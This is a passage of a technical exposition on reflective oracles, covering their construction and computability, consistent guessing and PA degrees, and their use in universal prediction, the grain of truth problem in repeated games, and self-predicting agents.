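The algorithm lists all queries as q₁, q₂, q₃, … and works with finite approximations. A k-partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries a probability of answering 1 that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The three 1-partial oracles assign q₁ the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1.

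To test a k-partial oracle, we run machines with it for at most k steps. When a machine makes one of the first k queries, and the partial oracle assigns this query the answer probability a, the machine receives

- 1 with probability a − 1/2ᵏ, and
- 0 with probability 1 − a − 1/2ᵏ,

where we replace a negative number by 0. Otherwise the run stops without output, as it also does if the machine makes a later query. (The paper's definition has only half this margin, but a later step of the proof needs the full one.) This gives cautious underestimates of how often the machine outputs 0 and 1. The partial oracle passes if it obeys the two rules for the first k queries when we use these underestimates as the output probabilities. The test is a finite calculation.

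A (k + 1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial oracle if their answer probabilities for the first k queries differ by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The algorithm starts with a 1-partial oracle that passes and keeps looking for an extension that passes too. If there is none, it goes back and tries a different choice. Three facts make this work:

1. The search can always continue somewhere. If we take any reflective oracle and round its answer probabilities to the nearest multiple of 1/2ᵏ for each k, every partial oracle we get passes and extends the one before.
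2. The choices settle. Each level has only finitely many candidates, so the algorithm revises its choice there only finitely often.
3. The limit is reflective. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability above p when it uses the limit oracle. From some level on, the underestimates are above p too, so every partial oracle that passes answers 1 to (M, p) with certainty, and so does the limit. The same reasoning works for output 0.

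The algorithm is explicit, but the first fact assumes that a reflective oracle exists, so the proof, which Leike and colleagues describe as a constructive existence proof, still depends on Kakutani's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues adapt the algorithm to produce an oracle that follows the step convention.

### Why this oracle cannot decide halting

Leike and colleagues conclude that reflective oracles are not halting oracles, a conclusion that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, repeats. More exactly, no machine T decides halting with every reflective oracle, where T must output 1 with probability above 1/2 if a given program halts, and 0 with probability above 1/2 if it doesn't. (Both texts ask only that T output 1 with probability *below* 1/2 in the second case. That is too weak, because a machine that runs the program and outputs 1 when it finishes meets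 this condition without an oracle.)

Suppose that T did this, and let O be the limit computable reflective oracle. O then answers correctly and with certainty whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 on a given program. So machines with O can decide halting, and since O is limit computable, they can also calculate O's answer probabilities to within 1/3. Let Y estimate the probability that O answers 1 to (Y, 1/2) this way, and output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Y's output doesn't depend on chance, so O must answer (Y, 1/2) with certainty. But if O always answers 1, Y outputs 0, and if O always answers 0, Y outputs 1, so O's answer is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that O is reflective.

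Any machine can estimate an answer probability by repeating the query, but the estimates vary from run to run. If O answers (Y, 1/2) with a fair coin flip, Y therefore outputs 0 about half the time, and there is no contradiction. The contradiction requires an estimate that is the same on every run, which a machine could compute if it could decide halting.

A simpler version of the argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable. If an ordinary program could calculate the answer probabilities to within 1/3, Y could run that program instead of consulting O. Y would then be an ordinary machine that always halts, and O would be wrong about it. A coin-flipping machine that halts with probability 1 can't give each answer as often as O does either, because a program could then calculate the answer probabilities by going through all the possible sequences of flips.

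### Consistent guessing

The proof that O is not computable uses only O's answers about ordinary machines that halt. Scott Aaronson studied this weaker requirement in *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines* and named it the consistent guessing problem. Given a machine N that outputs 0 or 1 if it halts, a consistent guessing oracle must return N's output if N halts and may return either number if N runs forever, so it doesn't have to reveal whether N halts. No program can do this, because a machine could run the program on its own code and output the opposite of the program's answer.

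Aaronson used the consistent guessing problem to prove Rosser's theorem, which states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic must leave some sentence undecided if a program can list its axioms. Suppose such a theory did decide every sentence. To guess the output of N, we could search for a proof or disproof of "N outputs 1", and guess 1 if we find a proof and 0 if we find a disproof. If N outputs 1, the theory proves it. If N outputs 0, the theory proves that, and so disproves "N outputs 1". Since the theory is consistent, we would never find the wrong one, so a program could solve the problem. After a reader pointed out that Kleene's 1967 textbook contains essentially the same argument, Aaronson called his version a popularization of it.

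A reflective oracle for machines that may never halt provides consistent guesses through the query (N, 1/2). If N outputs 1, it does so with probability 1, so the oracle must answer 1. If N outputs 0, the oracle must answer 0. If N runs forever, the oracle may give either answer, possibly a different one each time. A machine can keep its guess stable by storing the first answer and reusing it.

The oracle's randomness alone does not make this possible, since Simpson proves that a machine with only coin flips has probability 0 of producing a correct guess for every N. Suppose a machine did this with positive probability. Then there would be a finite set of opening sequences of flips such that, when the flips begin with one of them, the machine succeeds with probability more than three quarters. For each N, an ordinary program could search the continuations of these openings until more than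 a quarter of them, by probability, gave the same guess. Wrong guesses have a probability of less than a quarter, so that guess would be correct. The program would therefore solve the problem without randomness, which is impossible.

### Taylor's proof that guessing is easier than deciding

With a halting oracle, we can make consistent guesses by running N if it halts and answering 0 if it doesn't. Aaronson asked whether consistent guessing is strictly easier than the halting problem. Taylor (2024), in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, proved that it is, in the sense that every machine fails to decide halting with at least one consistent guessing oracle.

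The main step is to show that a program can list the machines that halt with every consistent guessing oracle. For a machine M, Taylor writes down a theory in propositional logic, whose basic statements are "the oracle answers 1 about N", for each N, "M reaches state s", for each s, and "M halts". Its axioms

- give the correct answer about each N that halts;
- say that M reaches its starting state, and which state follows each state, depending on the oracle's answer if M consults it there;
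- say that M halts if it reaches a final state.

A program can list these axioms, because it can run all the machines N side by side and add an axiom whenever one halts. If M halts with every consistent guessing oracle, "M halts" is true whenever the axioms are true, so it is provable and a search will find the proof. If M runs forever with some consistent guessing oracle, we can take that oracle's answers, mark the states that M reaches as reached, and make "M halts" false. All the axioms are then true, so "M halts" is not provable.

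Whether M halts with every consistent guessing oracle thus depends only on whether a search halts, so 0′ can decide it. If a machine R could decide the halting problem using any consistent guessing oracle, we could replace each call to 0′ in any machine that uses 0′ with a run of R. The new machine would halt with every consistent guessing oracle exactly when the old one halts with 0′. So 0′ could decide halting for machines that use 0′, which the argument with E rules out.

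### PA degrees and low oracles

A reader of Taylor's proof replied that computability theorists had long studied consistent guessing under the name of PA degrees. PA stands for Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. An oracle has PA degree if it has the same computing power as some completion of these axioms, meaning a consistent extension that proves or refutes every sentence.

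The proof of Rosser's theorem shows how to get consistent guesses from a completion. To get a completion from consistent guesses, we go through all sentences in order and add either φ or "not φ" for each sentence φ. We use a machine that searches in parallel for a contradiction from φ and from "not φ", each taken together with the axioms and our earlier choices. It outputs 0 if it finds a contradiction from φ first and 1 if it finds one from "not φ" first. We add "not φ" if the consistent guess about its output is 0, and φ if the guess is 1. If our choices so far are consistent with the axioms, at most one of the two sentences can lead to a contradiction, and this rule adds the other. If neither does, either choice is safe. Simpson notes that the choice of theory makes no difference, and completions of set theory are no harder to find.

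Simpson proves that any consistent guessing oracle can compute a member of every nonempty effectively closed set of infinite bit sequences. A set is effectively closed if some program, reading the bits of a sequence, eventually halts when the sequence is not in the set and never halts when it is. In *PA Relative to an Enumeration Oracle*, Goh, Kalimullin, Miller and colleagues use this property as a definition, calling an oracle B PA relative to A if B computes a member of every nonempty set that is effectively closed relative to A.

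An oracle with fixed answers cannot be PA relative to itself, because it would then have to provide consistent guesses about machines that use it, including a liar. A reflective oracle can provide such guesses only because its answers may be random. Goh and colleagues extend the definition to enumeration oracles, which list the members of a set but never confirm that something is not in it. They study several classes of these oracles, including one they name the ⟨self⟩-PA degrees.

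The same reader also explained Taylor's result using the low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in the early 1970s. An oracle A is low if the ordinary halting oracle, 0′, can compute A's jump, which means deciding halting for machines that use A. By the theorem, every nonempty effectively closed set has a low member. *Limit complexities revisited* (2008) gives a short proof and applies the theorem to sequences that separate two sets, as a consistent guessing oracle separates the machines that output 1 from those that output 0.

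The proof narrows down the set by considering the oracle machines one at a time. For each machine, we ask whether it runs forever with some sequence in the current set as its oracle. If so, we keep only the sequences with which it runs forever. If not, it halts with all of them, and we keep the whole set. The set stays nonempty and effectively closed after each step. By compactness, at least one sequence remains in the set through every step, and each step determines whether the machine considered there halts with that sequence. The oracle 0′ can answer all these questions, because whenever an effectively closed set is empty, a finite search can confirm it.

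Some consistent guessing oracle A is therefore low, meaning that its jump A′ is no stronger than 0′. No low oracle can decide halting. If A could, it would be at least as strong as 0′, and A′ would be at least as strong as 0″, which is strictly stronger than 0′.

### A low reflective oracle

The reader added, without proof, that low reflective oracles also exist. To check this, we need to show that the reflective oracles form an effectively closed set. We can represent an oracle as an infinite sequence of bits by writing each answer probability in binary and merging all the digits.

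An oracle breaks the rule for answer 1 if some machine M outputs 1 with probability above p, but the oracle answers 1 to (M, p) with probability below 1. Both facts can be confirmed from finitely many digits of the oracle's answer probabilities. We saw in the existence proof that the first depends on only finitely many of these probabilities and survives small changes to them. The second depends on a single answer probability, and finitely many of its digits are enough to rule out the value 1. The same holds for the rule for answer 0, as long as we state it in terms of the probability that M outputs 0. A program that checks all queries for longer and longer will therefore find any violation, so the set of reflective oracles is effectively closed. By Kakutani's theorem, it is also nonempty.

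So some reflective oracle is low. The argument also works for the step convention if we add the digits of the cutoffs to the sequence, because any failure of the equations for eval shows up after finitely many digits too.

Lowness is stronger than limit computability. The ordinary halting oracle, 0′, can compute any low oracle and also decide halting for machines that use it. In particular, 0′ can decide which queries about machines that always halt are ties, although no machine with the reflective oracle can perform this equality test.

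It also follows that finding a reflective oracle is exactly as hard as consistent guessing. We can get consistent guesses from a reflective oracle's answer probabilities by calculating the probability for (N, 1/2) to within 1/3 and rounding it to 0 or 1. Conversely, any consistent guessing oracle can compute a member of every nonempty effectively closed set, so it can compute the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle.

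### Hiding the halting problem in ties

Some reflective oracles are at least as powerful as a halting oracle. Let C₁, C₂, C₃, … be machines that each flip a fair coin and output the result, and that differ only in unused code. Every query (Cₙ, 1/2) is a tie, so the oracle may answer it in any way. In particular, it may always answer 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and always answer 0 if it runs forever.

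Theorem 2.1 of the 2015 paper lets us fix these answers and find an oracle that obeys the rules for all other queries. The fixed answers also obey the rules, because the machines Cₙ never query the oracle and output 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The resulting oracle is therefore reflective, and a single query to it is enough to decide whether the nth program halts.

This doesn't contradict the corollary of Leike and colleagues, which rules out only a machine that decides halting with *every* reflective oracle. A machine that queries the oracle about Cₙ gets useless answers from most reflective oracles. Leike and colleagues explain their result by saying that the oracle's random answers remove the information needed to decide halting. This is true of some reflective oracles, but the definition permits random answers at these ties without requiring them.

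An oracle that encodes the halting problem in this way can't be limit computable, because the argument with Y would then apply to it. But if we run the search through partial oracles with the answers about the coins fixed in advance and supplied by 0′, the resulting oracle is limit computable relative to 0′, so 0″ can compute it. The same method can encode 0″, all the truths of arithmetic, or any other set of numbers, so there is no upper limit on the power of a reflective oracle.

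However, reflective oracles do not all share the power to solve any uncomputable problem that has exactly one correct answer, yes or no, for each input. Suppose that for every reflective oracle, some machine solves such a problem using that oracle. One of these oracles is low, so 0′ can solve the problem. By another theorem in Simpson's notes, every nonempty effectively closed set also has a hyperimmune-free member, which means that for every function the member can compute, some ordinary program computes a function that grows faster. Some reflective oracle is therefore hyperimmune-free, and so is the problem, because that oracle can be used to solve it. Simpson observes that every hyperimmune-free problem that 0′ can solve is computable, so an ordinary program can solve this one without an oracle.

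Access to an unspecified reflective oracle therefore helps only with tasks that have many acceptable solutions, such as consistent guessing.

### Oracles for short-running machines

To get a computable oracle, we have to require less of it. Appel's *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* requires correct answers only about machines that finish quickly.

The obvious version fails. Suppose the oracle must be right about any machine that, on input n, finishes within a time polynomial in n. Let M be a machine that halts after a very long time, and let B be the machine that does the following on input n:

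1. It runs M for n steps and returns M's output if M has halted.
2. Otherwise, it asks the oracle whether B outputs 1 on input 2ⁿ, and returns the answer.

B is fast, because writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n binary digits, so the oracle must be right about it. But each call gives B exponentially more time. If we start with n = 10, the second machine in the chain runs M for 1,024 steps, and the third for a number of steps with 309 decimal digits. If M halts, the chain eventually reaches a machine that can run M to the end, and its output passes back to the start. The oracle would therefore give the correct output for every machine that halts. That would make it a consistent guessing oracle, and no program can compute such an oracle.

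Appel fixes this by setting a limit at the start that applies to the whole chain. Given an increasing function f and an input of size n, every machine that the first one queries the oracle about, directly or through other machines, must keep its running time and the length of its queries within f(n). If a machine exceeds the limit, the oracle may return any answer. Only finitely many queries are short enough to matter, so finding suitable answers resembles finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite game, which an algorithm can do.

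Appel argues that these oracles still let a machine solve any problem solvable in a limited amount of memory, even if the direct calculation would take exponentially longer. The machine carries out a few steps and then asks the oracle about a second machine that continues from that point, which asks about a third, and so on. Appel compares this to a long line of people who each do a little work on the same sheet of paper and pass it on.

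A single query also settles whether a problem has a solution that is quick to check. A machine generates a string of m random bits and outputs 1 if the string is a solution. It outputs 1 with probability at least 1/2ᵐ if a solution exists, and never outputs 1 otherwise. The query uses half of 1/2ᵐ as its threshold, so neither case is a tie. With a threshold of 0, the query would be a tie when no solution exists, and the oracle could answer 1.

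Appel calls the work very preliminary and says it took about two hours. A commenter found the proof of the result about memory unclear and the existence proof not rigorous, but expected the existence proof to work. The commenter also asked for an upper bound on what these oracles can do, which the post does not give.

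## Universal prediction with and without a hierarchy

In universal prediction, the task is to predict a sequence of bits, one at a time, without knowing what produces them. Every reflective oracle makes possible a best predictor that belongs to the same class as the hypotheses it is compared with. No halting oracle does this, although some reflective oracles are weaker than the ordinary halting oracle.

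### Solomonoff's predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses. A hypothesis ν assigns each finite string x a probability ν(x) that the sequence begins with x. Each hypothesis gets a positive weight w(ν), which is smaller the longer its shortest description, and the weights add up to at most 1. The predictor is the mixture

S(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

and its forecast that the next bit after x is 1 is S(x1)/S(x).

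S(x) is at least w(ν)ν(x) for every ν and x, so we say that S dominates each hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a 20-bit description and weight 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Then S gives data of any length at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. If the hypothesis gives the actual sequence probability 1, S(x) never falls below 2⁻²⁰ along that sequence. S(x) at least halves each time S gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 20 times.

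No program can list programs for exactly the computable probability distributions, which would be the natural class to include. Suppose one could. Then the mixture of the listed distributions, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, would be computable, and we could use it to compute a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we calculate the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1, to within 1/8, and choose 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The mixture gives each chosen bit a probability of at most 5/8, so it gives the first n bits at most (5/8)ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed positive weight. But the sequence is computable, so the distribution that assigns it probability 1 is on the list, and the mixture must always give the first n bits at least that distribution's weight, which is a contradiction.

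Solomonoff's method therefore uses a larger class, the lower semicomputable hypotheses, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Each describes the output of a program that flips coins and prints bits. The program may get stuck at any point, which ends the sequence and loses some probability. Listing all such programs lists the whole class, and S belongs to it. But S's forecasts are ratios of two numbers that we can only approximate from below, and a ratio may rise or fall as the approximations improve, so the forecasts are only limit computable. They can't be computable, because the contrary sequence would then be computable too, and S would have to dominate it.

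Adding an oracle moves the problem to a higher level without solving it, as Kusum explains. Let A be an oracle with fixed answers, and let S_A be the best predictor for all hypotheses that a machine with A can approximate from below. No machine with A can compute the forecasts of S_A, since such a machine could then also compute the sequence contrary to S_A. A machine with the jump A′ can compute them. But someone who has A′ should also consider hypotheses that use A′, and these include the sequence contrary to S_A. The best predictor for this larger class makes only finitely many bad forecasts on that sequence, but it has its own contrary sequence, and no machine with A′ can compute its forecasts.

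### A class that contains its own best predictor

The hypotheses now share a fixed reflective oracle O that follows the step convention. Each hypothesis is a machine that uses O to produce the next bit from the bits so far, and O completes its output probabilities. Listing all the machines lists this reflective class. Completion makes each member a proper probability distribution, and a machine with O can compute its forecasts by binary search. The computable distributions have no such computable list, and the forecasts of lower semicomputable hypotheses are not computable in general.

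The class also contains a predictor ξ that dominates every member. If the weights were computable and added up to 1, a machine with O could simply compute the mixture. But weights that depend on shortest descriptions can only be approximated from below, and they add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Kleene's theorem to write a machine Q that has its own code. After the string x, Q outputs the bit b with probability

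Σ w(ν) ν(xb) / ξ(x),

where ξ(x) is the probability that Q itself, once completed, gives to x. Q finds ξ(x) by asking O about Q's forecasts after shorter strings, so it never has to run itself. The probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1, but O completes them. Completion never lowers the probability of an output, so

ξ(xb) ≥ ξ(x) · Σ w(ν) ν(xb) / ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(xb),

which is what dominance requires.

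With a halting oracle, computable forecasts would lead to a contradiction. To see what happens with O instead, let X be the machine that, after x, queries O on whether Q outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and returns the opposite of the answer. X is a machine with access to O, so ξ dominates it with weight 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of X's shortest description.

Whenever ξ's forecast differs from 1/2, X is certain to output the bit to which ξ gives the lower probability. The expected value of log₂(X(x)/ξ(x)), where x is the output of X so far, never falls from one step to the next, and it rises by more than 1 whenever the forecast is not 1/2. By dominance, the logarithm never exceeds k, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most k. With probability 1, ξ's forecasts are therefore all exactly 1/2 from some point on. Every query that X makes is then a tie, and the same bound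 implies that O's answers approach fair coin flips. X was built to contradict ξ, but it ends up producing a random sequence, for which 1/2 is the right forecast.

The reflective class still depends on the choice of O, but it contains every computable distribution for every O. Wyeth and colleagues ask whether any other distribution belongs to all of these classes. A hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to a single sequence belongs to all of them only if it is computable, because an unspecified reflective oracle helps only with problems that have many acceptable solutions.

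### Learning a rule about some of the bits

Consider a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything, even bits chosen by an adversary. A good predictor should learn the rule for the even bits, but the whole sequence may be uncomputable, so dominance over computable hypotheses doesn't guarantee this. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that S can fail. They used S's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that, infinitely often, S gives the correct even bit a probability at least a fixed amount below 1.

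Kusum proves that ξ always learns the rule. Let ν be the hypothesis that repeats the previous bit at even positions and copies ξ's forecast at odd positions. A machine with O can carry this out, so ν is in the reflective class. ν and ξ assign the same probabilities at odd positions, so those factors cancel in the ratio ν(x)/ξ(x), leaving the product of 1/ξ(correct bit) over the even positions. If ν has a 50-bit description, this product never exceeds 2⁵⁰. So whatever the odd bits are, ξ gives the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 50 times, and the probability it gives the correct even bit converges to 1.

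The same proof fails for S because a hypothesis that copies S's forecasts need not be lower semicomputable and belongs one level up in the hierarchy. Lattimore and colleagues found that S learns such rules if its forecasts are rescaled to add up to 1, and asked whether this extends to rules that give only the probability of a bit. Kusum shows that ξ learns these rules too, but the question remains open for the rescaled S.

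Kusum's general theorem covers rules that give only a range. After each string, a computable rule states a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1. Where it has nothing to say, the bounds are 0 and 1. Such a rule is an incomplete model, a notion from earlier work by Vanessa Kosoy, because many distributions satisfy it. The comparison hypothesis moves each forecast of ξ to the nearest point within the bounds. Suppose the bits come from any distribution that satisfies the rule, computable or not, and let d be the distance by which a forecast falls outside the bounds. Then

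expected sum of all d² ≤ (k + c)(ln 2)/2,

where k is the length in bits of a description of the rule and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If k + c is 100, the sum is at most about 35 on average. The expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is then at most about 3,500 over the whole infinite sequence.

The same method shows that ξ is calibrated on every sequence. For example, suppose each forecast between 0.6 and 0.7 has a weight that falls continuously to 0 at the ends of this range. If the total weight grows without limit, the difference between the weighted average of the forecasts and the weighted frequency of 1s among the corresponding bits tends to 0. If the forecasts were persistently too low, a hypothesis that raised them slightly would outperform ξ by an unlimited factor, contradicting dominance.

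The gradual weights are essential, as a contrary sequence without random bits shows. Its next bit is 0 if ξ's forecast is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The jump of O can compute this sequence because it can recognise when a forecast is exactly 1/2, but no machine with O can, since ξ gives every bit of it a probability of at most 1/2. Sorting the forecasts with a sharp cutoff at 1/2 would make ξ look wrong every time. But only finitely many forecasts can exceed 0.6, because a 0 follows each of them and calibration would otherwise fail. The same argument applies to forecasts below 0.4 and to any other margin around 1/2, so the forecasts converge to 1/2.

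### Recovering the class from the predictor

Any hypothesis that a machine can compute from the forecasts of ξ belongs to the reflective class. Kusum also asks the converse, whether a machine can compute every hypothesis in the class from those forecasts without O. Dominance doesn't guarantee this in general. For any distribution that gives every string positive probability, there is another that always stays within a factor of 2 of it but encodes, in small changes to some of its forecasts, a bit sequence that no machine can compute from the original.

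Kusum answers by building a second predictor, which stores the whole class in its forecasts. The strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on serve as storage places, one for each pair of a hypothesis and a string. If the hypothesis gives probability p to a 1 after its string, the new predictor's forecast at the storage place is

1/3 + p/3.

We recover p by multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1. The predictor agrees with ξ everywhere else. Any sequence passes through at most one storage place, the string that ends with its first 0, so the change lowers the probability assigned to a sequence by at most a factor of 3, and the new predictor still dominates the class. The hypotheses computable from the new predictor are exactly those in the class. It is an open question whether this is already true of ξ. It can't be true of S, because the sequence contrary to S is computable from S's forecasts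 but lies outside S's class.

### Several players and the grain of truth

In a game, each player's data come from other players who are also making predictions. Suppose players repeat the same game forever, and each maximizes expected discounted reward under a prior over the others' strategies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if the priors contain a grain of truth, which means roughly that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players whose priors cover that class.

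Leike and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They start with the class of strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. For any prior over this class, some best response is also in the class. This stops being true if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. We could add the missing best responses, but the players would then have to consider these too, which would change their best responses again. Leike and colleagues remark that this is typical of Bayesian agents, which usually have to be more powerful than their environment, as AIXI does.

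Their 2016 solution uses the reflective class as the class of environments. The mixture over this class is also in the class, so a machine with O can compute the mixture's forecasts. The machine can also compute the long-run value of each action to any precision, because discounting limits how much distant rewards matter. It then chooses between two actions with one query to O, as the agents in one-shot games do. The best response is therefore also a machine with O, and an environment containing several such agents belongs to the class each agent considers.

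Players who don't know the game can fail to learn to play well even if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the truth positive probability. Leike and colleagues give an example in repeated Matching Pennies. The first player, who wins when the coins match, keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. Against the other's routine, the first could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each has a dogmatic prior, under which any departure from its own routine very likely leads to zero reward forever. Neither player therefore tries anything else, and they never collect the evidence that would correct their priors.

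Thompson sampling avoids this problem. A player draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The random draws make the player explore. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling, then in any computable game, and for any margin, the probability that a given player's strategy is within that margin of a best response converges to 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist. Some such strategies are limit computable. The players generally don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so their strategies may be poor in those situations.

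### What the 2025 papers add

According to Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and maximize expected reward without deliberate exploration. Wyeth and colleagues define the class of all strategies that a machine with O can carry out, and construct a dominating strategy ζ in the same way as ξ. Each player uses ζ as its belief about every opponent and plays a best response from the same class. In any computable repeated game in which the players see one another's actions, play almost surely comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. This result drops the 2016 paper's requirement that the players know the others are Bayesian.

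In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability. As in one-shot games, the randomness comes from O's answers at ties. A player who maximizes expected reward always has a deterministic best response, but that response may lie outside the class.

Earlier impossibility results seemed to rule out such a theorem. John Nachbar's result assumes, among other conditions, that for each random strategy the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random strategy gives substantial probability. Wyeth and colleagues point to a strategy that breaks this condition. In round t, it queries O about what the tth machine is likely to do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class comes from some machine, say the seventh, and in round 7 the random strategy gives that machine's action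 probability 0.

By contrast, Dean Foster and Peyton Young found that players fail to learn to predict one another when a small random real number is added to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so the players don't randomize. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, and that O can make two values exactly equal by how it completes machines that don't halt. The two results concern different games, because the convergence theorem requires computable payoffs and a number drawn from a continuous range is uncomputable with probability 1.

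Wyeth and colleagues also apply the class to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions as well as its surroundings, and picks the next action with the highest expected reward given those predictions, rather than planning a whole course of action. For the predictions to be reliable, the agent's own policy has to be among the policies it considers. Catt's group assumed this without giving a class for which it is true, and the reflective strategies are such a class. Convergence to the best possible policy needs a further condition, roughly that the agent's predictions of its own later behavior don't become much worse after an action it would not normally take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that Solomonoff mixtures don't meet this condition.

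That paper predicts the agent and its environment together, as the output of one program, which it calls a universe. It uses reflective oracles to build a class of universes that includes all the computable ones and also those that contain agents reasoning about the whole class. It objects, however, that O may complete a machine that never halts in any way it likes, so these machines add arbitrary amounts to the mixture. (This doesn't prevent the forecasts from converging if the actual universe never gets stuck.)

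Its alternative is the reflective universal inductor, a mixture ρ over machines that have an oracle for ρ itself. A query to this oracle tests whether ρ gives the bit b a probability greater than p after the string x. Machines that get stuck contribute nothing to ρ from then on. The oracle and the mixture depend on each other, so here too the existence of a consistent pair needs a proof, which the paper gives. The construction has two limitations. All agents must share one prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle may have different ones. Also, before a machine makes its first query for a new bit, it must set a limit on how many queries it will make for that bit. This rules out planning over an infinite future, though agents can still plan a fixed number of steps ahead and lengthen that horizon over time.

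### One oracle for everyone

In all these results, the players' strategies use the same oracle O. Different reflective oracles can settle ties and complete machines differently, so a strategy that uses one oracle may not belong to the class defined by another. As we saw, we can choose a reflective oracle to compute any given bit sequence, including the deterministic one contrary to ξ. An opponent with that oracle could play this sequence in Matching Pennies against a player who uses ξ to predict the opponent's choices. The opponent would win every round in which ξ's forecast was not exactly 1/2. Both players would have a reflective oracle, but the opponent's strategy would have no weight in the other player's prior.

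Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that people share an oracle, though they speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It is easier to accept for an agent that predicts itself, since the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its surroundings. The surroundings need not use the oracle, as long as they belong to the class. The limit computable strategies do not remove the need for a shared oracle, because two players who approximate different reflective oracles still end up with different classes.
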